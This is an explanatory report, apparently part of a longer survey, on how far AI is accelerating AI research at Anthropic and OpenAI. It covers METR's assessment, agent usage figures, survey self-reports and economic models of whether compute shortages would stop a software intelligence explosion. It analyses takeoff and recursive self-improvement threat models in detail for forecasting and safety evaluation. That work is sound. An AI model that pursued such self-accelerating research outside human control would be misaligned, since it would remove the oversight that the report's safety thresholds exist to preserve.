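METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If overall progress has become twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably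 the biggest factor.

Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said they were meant to keep other developers from learning how to speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

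METR disclosed other weak points in the arrangement. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided computing power between capability and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

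METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Since Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, that conclusion too depends on trusting METR's judgement.

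### Could something else explain the jump?

After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have had its jump from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them at scale to reason through problems. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but did in late 2025, so each company sped up once, by a similar amount.

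This would fit METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It does not rule out a growing contribution from AI after that, which METR says its redacted evidence supports. If late reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep climbing along roughly the same steeper line. If AI is doing more of the research with each generation, the line should get steeper still, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate.

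One unusually good model could also be distorting the trend. Anthropic's Mythos models, first announced in April 2026, are larger than its earlier ones and scored well above them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support the view that there was one jump and no lasting change in pace, but he argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. A jump and a change of pace could also both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fit the points quite well.

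The result surprised some of the people who follow the subject most closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Given the alternative explanations, a lasting increase in pace seems likely, but a doubling caused by AI is much less certain.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, describes the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects growth in overall capability at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from more compute or other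 inputs.

Anthropic's statements about how much AI was accelerating its research changed quickly. In April, it said the acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling. The public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

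In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR disagreed about the early-warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended stock-market filing that it had. It said it based this on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy counts expectations as well as observations, Anthropic could meet the threshold without agreeing that AI had already doubled its pace.

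### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about what its AI agents do, but less about how fast its models are improving as a result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports that its researchers barely used coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that the median had reached $2,400 a day.

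The total running time of agents in the research organisation also overtook the total hours of human labour. It was lower before June 2026, but by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure counts time, so an agent that spends all afternoon on the wrong approach adds as much to it as one that spends the afternoon finding a better algorithm. Fortune (2026) mistakenly reported it as more than three days of research output for each human day.

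In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI cautioned that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so AI can't account for the whole increase. In a smaller sign of change, attendance fell at several teams' regular help sessions for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what researchers asked agents to do.

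OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a researcher intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

By October, agents were completing an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Their success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

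To estimate what such rates could mean for a researcher's time, suppose a task takes three hours by hand, briefing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and the researcher has to start again whenever the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 times |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

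Real gains could be larger, because a failed attempt often contains something useful and researchers can run several agents at once. They could be smaller if checking takes longer than half an hour. But a researcher whose agents succeed about half the time gets far less than a tenfold speed-up on those tasks.

OpenAI did not expect overall progress to keep up with its usage figures. As agents take over the easier tasks, people spend more time on work that is hard to automate, and that work then limits the pace. Computing power may become a tighter limit for the same reason. Safety restrictions can also slow the work, as they did when OpenAI paused some training in the summer. In September the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, though people still chose the research priorities.

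### Code and self-reports at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into the company's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

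Anthropic said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Many of its employees thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Human review of all the new code then became a bottleneck. Some of the work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but that estimate doesn't show how much sooner Anthropic could build its next model.

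The largest speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't carry over to real training runs. Like the agents' success with training-run checks at OpenAI, this result shows how well AI does when someone has already set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic found a much weaker advantage when it tested research judgement.

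In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research thought it was much lower and guessed that researchers were sped up by a factor of about 1.55. It also complained that the public had almost no information about how Anthropic had worded the question or how carefully people had answered.

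METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey results in it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared later.

### Why people overestimate the benefit

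METR had reason to distrust self-reports because of a randomised trial it ran in early 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their usual projects, with AI allowed on some tasks and not on others. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

We can't infer much from that result about how useful AI was by late 2026, because the tools in the study were much weaker and some of the developers had little experience with them. The developers' misjudgment still matters, though. They were skilled, yet their estimates of AI's effect on their own work were off by about 40 percentage points, and they were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

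METR found that developers were so unwilling to give up AI that it could no longer run a trial of the same kind. Between February and April 2026, it instead surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and other technical workers, asking separately about speed and value (METR, 2026). Speed means how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value means how much more useful the work was overall. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, which is a huge gain in speed but adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

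The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the value question. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

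The respondents were not a random sample. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more willing to answer. Still, the gap between speed and value appeared among the same people, so a poll about speed alone will probably overstate what AI adds to research.

### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by working from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. He combined code and everything else a researcher does in a Cobb-Douglas function, the same form that earlier combined labour and experiment compute. If $s$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, $M$ is the increase in code and nothing else has sped up, the researcher speed-up $U$ is

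$$U = M^{s}$$

With half the time spent on coding, this gives $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$.

The obvious objection is that code and other work may be poor substitutes. Ten times as much code is of little use to someone who has no time to think about the results. Kwa therefore let the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, vary. If $g$ is the increase in code written per hour of coding and researchers divide their time as productively as possible, then

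$$M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}, \qquad U = \left[s\,g^{\sigma-1} + (1-s)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

For each value of $\sigma$, the observed eightfold increase fixes both $g$ and $U$:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
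| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The estimate barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so each hour of coding must have become extremely productive for output to rise eightfold. That leaves them much more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller gain per hour explains the same output. The two effects nearly cancel because 8 is close to $e^2$, or 7.4. At a different multiple, the result would depend more on the elasticity of substitution.

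The estimated speed-up depends a good deal on the coding share, $s$, which Kwa set at one half, though he said he was unsure of it. In his simplest version, a share of one third would lower the speed-up to exactly 2, and a share of 70% would raise it to 4.3.

Kwa raised most of the other objections himself. AI may speed up trivial code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the speed-up falls to about 2. But AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, so wordiness probably explains only a small part of the rise to 8 times by mid-2026.

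A harder problem is code that works but achieves little. Kwa's colleagues at METR generate plenty of it, including a tool that maps the tasks in a project. The model assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may write more code because AI has made it fun. A commenter on Kwa's note described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often, with the gain coming from easier testing. If AI research works the same way, the value of the extra code depends on whether easier testing leads to more discoveries or only to more failed ideas.

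Kwa estimated a researcher speed-up of about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. His estimate covers only coding, so any help from AI with reading, planning or analysis would add to it. It is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that overall progress was well under twice as fast. Under Redwood Research's weights for labour and compute, a 2.8-fold researcher speed-up makes software research only about 1.8 times as fast.

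### Does doubling progress require tenfold faster researchers?

Cotra worked in the opposite direction, from METR's estimate of capability back to the researchers. She reasoned in four steps:

1. Overall capability is growing twice as fast, mostly because of AI.
2. Training compute has not sped up, so software must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty.
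3. Research labour and experiment compute matter about equally to software progress. If only labour speeds up, its speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the speed-up must be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

That would be as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten working days for each day that passed elsewhere. Cotra called the figure very uncertain but said it was close to what Anthropic's staff said about themselves.

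The first two steps depend on how much progress has accelerated. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. With that split, software must improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. For METR's lower figure, a 1.4-fold speedup, software would need to improve only 1.6 times as fast. Both calculations also assume that the capability index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so that gaining points twice as fast means effective compute is doubling twice as often. If the new models are better only at the kinds of task in the index, the real acceleration is smaller.

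The third step depends even more on the weight given to labour. Redwood Research prefers an exponent of 0.55, close to Cotra's one half, but considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies those exponents before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

| Speed-up in overall progress due to AI | Labour exponent 0.7 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
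| 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| 1.8 times | 3.1 times | 4.2 times | 14 times |
| 2 times | 3.7 times | 5.3 times | 21 times |

The required researcher speed-up could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 21 times, even if labour and compute substitute for each other as easily as Cobb-Douglas assumes. Ho and Whitfill's spending figures, which give labour a one-third share, would put it near the top of that range for a full doubling. Redwood Research interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring a speed-up of about 8 times, while Anthropic's statements in April implied roughly 40 times.

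Cotra's fourth step may understate how much harder improvements become to find. This example uses the Jones equation with $\lambda = 1$, returns to research of 1, software growth of 1.1 a year before the acceleration, and equal shares for labour and compute. If software improves 2.5 times as fast for six months, it ends up about 2.3 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. The next improvement is then 2.3 times as hard to find, so keeping up the pace takes 2.5 × 2.3, or 5.7, times the research input Anthropic would have had without AI. Because labour's share is only half, researchers would have to be 5.7², or about 33, times as fast.

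| Pace of software progress, compared with before | Researcher speed-up needed at first | Researcher speed-up needed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 5 times |
| 2 times | 4 times | 12 times |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 33 times |

Nothing published about agents or surveys supports a 33-fold speed-up. So if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, the returns to research are probably above 1 (returns of 2 would lower the 33 to 14), or labour matters more than Cotra assumed. Otherwise, AI has sped up progress by less than the headline figure. Cotra's tenfold estimate is a reasonable middle value, but these calculations don't justify much confidence in it.

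The agreement with staff reports adds little evidence. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In the spring, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain, while Redwood Research guessed that the gain was 1.55-fold. Scaling the 12-fold figure down by the same ratio would give a little under 5.

Cotra then considers how quickly the acceleration could compound, which depends on whether the researcher speed-up keeps growing. In the same equation, a speed-up that arrives once and then stays fixed soon loses most of its effect. Software progress that starts at 2.5 times the old pace would slow to about 1.25 times within a year. If Anthropic holds its new pace through 2027 without faster growth in staff or computing power, either each new model is making the company's researchers faster than the last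 one did, or ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as the equation assumes.

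## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop a software takeoff?

Researchers with an idea for improving AI usually have to train a model to find out whether it works, and training takes chips. Suppose a company's 1,000 researchers share 500,000 chips for experiments, or 500 chips each. If the company replaces them with a million AI researchers and buys no new chips, there is only half a chip for each, and most of them will be waiting to run their experiments. The objection to a software takeoff is that this wait would limit how fast AI improves, however good the researchers' ideas were.

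Under the Cobb-Douglas form used so far, extra labour adds less when chips stay fixed, but enough of it can still make up for any shortage of chips. The objection is that some shortages are too severe for any amount of labour to overcome.

### How much more researchers can do with the same chips

Economists have a more general formula, the constant-elasticity production function, in which the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ can take any positive value:

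$$F(L,K) = \left[\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

As before, $L$ is research labour, $K$ is experiment compute and $F$ is research input. $\alpha$ is labour's initial share of research input. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, either input can replace the other fairly easily. Below 1, the scarcer input limits research input, which can never exceed $(1-\alpha)^{1/\rho}$ times its starting level if $K$ stays fixed.

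In the table, $\alpha$ is one half and compute is held fixed. The last column gives the returns to research, $r$, that software progress would need to keep accelerating once labour has grown a hundredfold.

| Elasticity | Research input with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling | $r$ needed after the hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | none | 1.1 |
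| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | none | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 5 times | 5 times | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 101 |

At an elasticity of 0.7, the first hundredfold increase in labour produces most of the gain in research output that any increase could. The last column rises steeply because labour's contribution shrinks as labour becomes plentiful. For any elasticity below 1, the required $r$ keeps rising as the AI workforce grows, so acceleration must eventually stop unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

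Software progress could still start fast with a ceiling on research input. Suppose $r = 1$, there is no penalty for parallel work, and software efficiency has been growing at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, which triples it annually. If unlimited AI labour multiplies research input by five, software becomes 6.5 times as efficient in the first year. After that, it gains only the same absolute amount each year, because research input has stopped growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. Within two and a half years, software would be less efficient than if it had kept tripling every year.

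Some modellers give labour no role in algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input, so adding researchers would not speed up progress in its model. The paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that it is plausible and keeps the model simple.

### What four companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They gathered 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

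Their method relies on prices. Computing has become much cheaper compared with researchers' wages, and a company that keeps its costs down should respond by using more computing per researcher. How strongly it responds reveals the elasticity:

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

Here $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of computing. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company with an elasticity of 1 doubles its computing per researcher. With an elasticity of 2.58 it uses six times as much, and with an elasticity of zero the amount stays the same.

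Whitfill and Wu ran this calculation twice, once counting raw computing power and once counting near-frontier experiments, which are test runs comparable in size to the company's main training runs. In the second version, a company that trains models ten times as large needs ten times the experiment compute to run the same number of tests.

| Data used | Elasticity, counting raw compute | Elasticity, counting near-frontier experiments |
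|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The model doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. So an explosion is possible for any $r$ above 1 under the first version, but is practically ruled out under the second.

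The two versions differ because the price of computing falls in one and rises in the other. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If they were buying raw compute, its price had fallen sharply, and they were shifting their spending toward it, as companies do when they can use one input in place of another. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, the price had risen sharply, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Spending a larger share on something that has become more expensive suggests that they could not do without it.

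Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This weakens the second version most because, as they acknowledge, it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, as a control on one side and, divided by three, as the measure of research compute on the other. Much of that version's very close fit to the data therefore follows automatically from how the variables are defined.

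The first version probably overstates the elasticity. Better software lets each chip run more experiments, so the real price of an experiment of a given kind fell faster than the rental price of chips. Allowing for this would lower the estimate from 2.58 towards 1, though not below it. The variant in the bottom row is already below 1, at 0.89, which implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times. So even when compute is measured in the way most favourable to an explosion, we can't tell from the data whether a ceiling exists.

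### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson had answered the objection a few months earlier in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The best-known figure at the time was an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited it and argued that a similar value in AI research would end an explosion before software became even ten times as efficient. Other estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times the current pace of progress.

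Davidson thought such figures were a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure short-term effects. Over longer periods the elasticity looks closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. Finally, the figures measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that raising every researcher at a company to the level of its best would make progress six times as fast.

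These are good reasons to distrust 0.7. But the first is that nobody has tested the elasticity over several orders of magnitude, so it could turn out lower as easily as higher.

Davidson argues for a higher elasticity mostly from the maximum speeds that lower values imply. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could not speed up software progress even tenfold, since with the same chips they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, test ideas on smaller models and make all the code run faster. A factory making washing machines has far less room for such improvements. He concludes that the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and that within this range the limit would matter little until research labour had grown by about five orders of magnitude. He also grants that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

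That conclusion understates the effect of the shortage because it is based on the speed of progress, not on whether progress is still accelerating. With a thousand times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives 10 times the research input, about a third of the 32 times that an elasticity of 1 gives. For progress to keep accelerating from that point at the lower elasticity, $r$ would have to be about 5. Eth and Davidson's estimate of $r$, before they corrected it for fixed hardware, was 1 to 4. At the low end of Davidson's elasticity range, then, a software explosion would stop accelerating long before it came near the ceiling.

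His strongest reply is that the number of experiments isn't fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow with software, and research input grows in step with them, so there is no ceiling and progress accelerates whenever $r$ is above 1, whatever the elasticity.

Sceptics answer that researchers need experiments close to the scale of the largest training runs, and that more efficient software doesn't let them run more of these. A test that uses 1% of a company's chips still uses 1% of them after the algorithms improve. Davidson replied that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have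 slowed, but it did not.

The answer therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that can learn from runs a thousandth of full size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments. They treat this advantage as constant. If AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small runs, the supply of useful experiments would keep growing without new chips, whereas a single improvement would increase it only once.

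The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. But Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some ideas can't be usefully tested on small models at all. Training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason at length, for example, would probably have achieved little.

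In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues called the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They wrote that the limited data suggest software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they could not tell whether experiments must. The coauthors include Davidson, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, and their uncertainty is more significant because OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies best placed to find out.

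Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion despite compute limits. He defined an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year, with no new hardware.

### Progress that came from larger training runs

Davidson's historical argument is that algorithms seemed to keep improving while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, but part of that improvement may have come from larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues list training compute as a possible bottleneck separate from experiment compute, and in a software-only takeoff both would be fixed.

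In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that the computation a language model needed to reach a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

In one set of experiments, researchers changed one component of a small language model at a time, such as its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) or its method of tracking word order, and measured how much more computation the altered model needed to reach the same quality. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the innovations made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as a pre-2017 one at small scale, well below the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their individual gains.

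A second set of experiments compared the Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the design behind nearly all language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The Transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they aimed for higher quality. Removing the refinements made since 2017 made the Transformer somewhat less efficient, by about the same factor at every size.

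They then extended these lines to the scale of large training runs in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The total is lower than in the earlier version of the study, which Tadepalli used, but nearly nine-tenths of the gain, counted in doublings, still comes from two changes whose value increases with scale. For very small models, the same decade of research brought a gain of perhaps a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would have brought.

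This matters for a takeoff on fixed chips because the measured rate of progress includes gains that come from larger training runs rather than new discoveries. Suppose a company adopts the latest type of Transformer, invents nothing more, and trains a larger one each year. Its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The 63% improvement would disappear once training runs stopped growing. Any estimate of $r$ that credits those gains to researchers is too high, and it would be most misleading when chips are fixed.

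It also weakens Davidson's argument from history. Larger training runs were getting more out of the Transformer every year, which could have sustained progress even as near-frontier experiments grew scarcer.

But scale-dependence doesn't rule out a takeoff. A company that automated research now would have far more computing power than anyone had in 2017, so a new design as superior to the Transformer as the Transformer was to the LSTM would deliver its full benefit immediately. Small experiments might well hint at its advantage. Even in the study's smallest runs, the modern Transformer was several times better, though later refinements account for part of that gap, and nobody could have predicted the eventual factor of 352 from it. However, the study found only one design change this large in eleven years, and a software explosion would need a steady supply of them or a great many smaller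 improvements.

The extrapolation is also very long, from LSTM runs that used under $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations to a 2023 figure for about $10^{22}$. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. But more careful tuning of the LSTM might narrow the difference in slope further. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on training data.

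### Progress that came from better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If software progress were tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho doubted that design changes could explain a gain that large, since the two models have fairly similar designs. He thought innovations whose benefits depend on scale explained part of the gain, and better data explained a good deal of the rest.

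Beren Millidge had argued that most algorithmic progress comes from better data (*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, 2025). In Ho's summary, developers moved from raw web text to heavily filtered, often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they now spend billions on it. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, can save a lot of computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability using 3% of the training compute.

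Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly by training models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every stage between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest recipe and the newest data cut it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold reduction that multiplying the two would suggest.

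All of these models were small, and small models have little capacity to spare for bad data, so larger ones may benefit less from careful filtering. Patel and Han also point out that many innovations in model design make enormous training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models can't show.

If data is the main source of progress, the shortage of chips looks less severe in one respect. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research observed that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial, filtering the text in different ways and checking how well a model trained on it performs. AI systems could also write large numbers of automatically graded practice tasks, which takes more labour than compute. Ho wondered whether better training tasks alone might be enough for an explosion.

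Other kinds of data progress have limits or use the same chips that experiments need. The collections that Patel and Han compared are mostly selected from the same crawl of the public web, and better selection can only improve them so much. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps a company catch up more than it helps the leader pull ahead. Generating new training text with a model uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

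Forethought argued in September 2026 that a lack of data would slow the early stages of a software explosion without stopping it from accelerating. When AI researchers invent a new technique, there is no human writing about it for the next model to learn from, so they have to generate millions of examples themselves. Every later technique has the same problem, so each step takes longer, but the ratio between the lengths of successive steps stays the same. This holds if the work of producing and checking examples stays in proportion to the rest of the work. If more advanced techniques need disproportionately more examples, or examples that take longer to check, the delays grow and the explosion can stop accelerating.

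Ho thinks software has been improving about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, rather than threefold as an older estimate had it. The faster rate makes an explosion look more likely. But part of that progress came from larger training runs, which makes an explosion look less likely, and he gave this more weight. He put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%, near the bottom of Davidson's range for much the same event. That would be five years of progress in one year at Ho's tenfold rate, or more than ten years of progress at the older rate.

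## Would waiting times, coordination or human control slow automated research?

An AI company with all the chips it wanted would still face delays. Its AI researchers would have to wait for some experiments to finish before designing the next ones. They would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, and people might insist on choosing the experiments or approving the results. The company or a government could also slow the research on purpose.

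### Experiments that have to run in order

Researchers often cannot plan an experiment until they know the result of the previous one. If a line of work consists of twenty experiments that must be run in sequence, and each lasts three days, the whole line takes sixty days. With a thousand times as many chips, a company could pursue a thousand such lines at once, and the best of them would probably produce a better result than a single line would, but each would still take sixty days.

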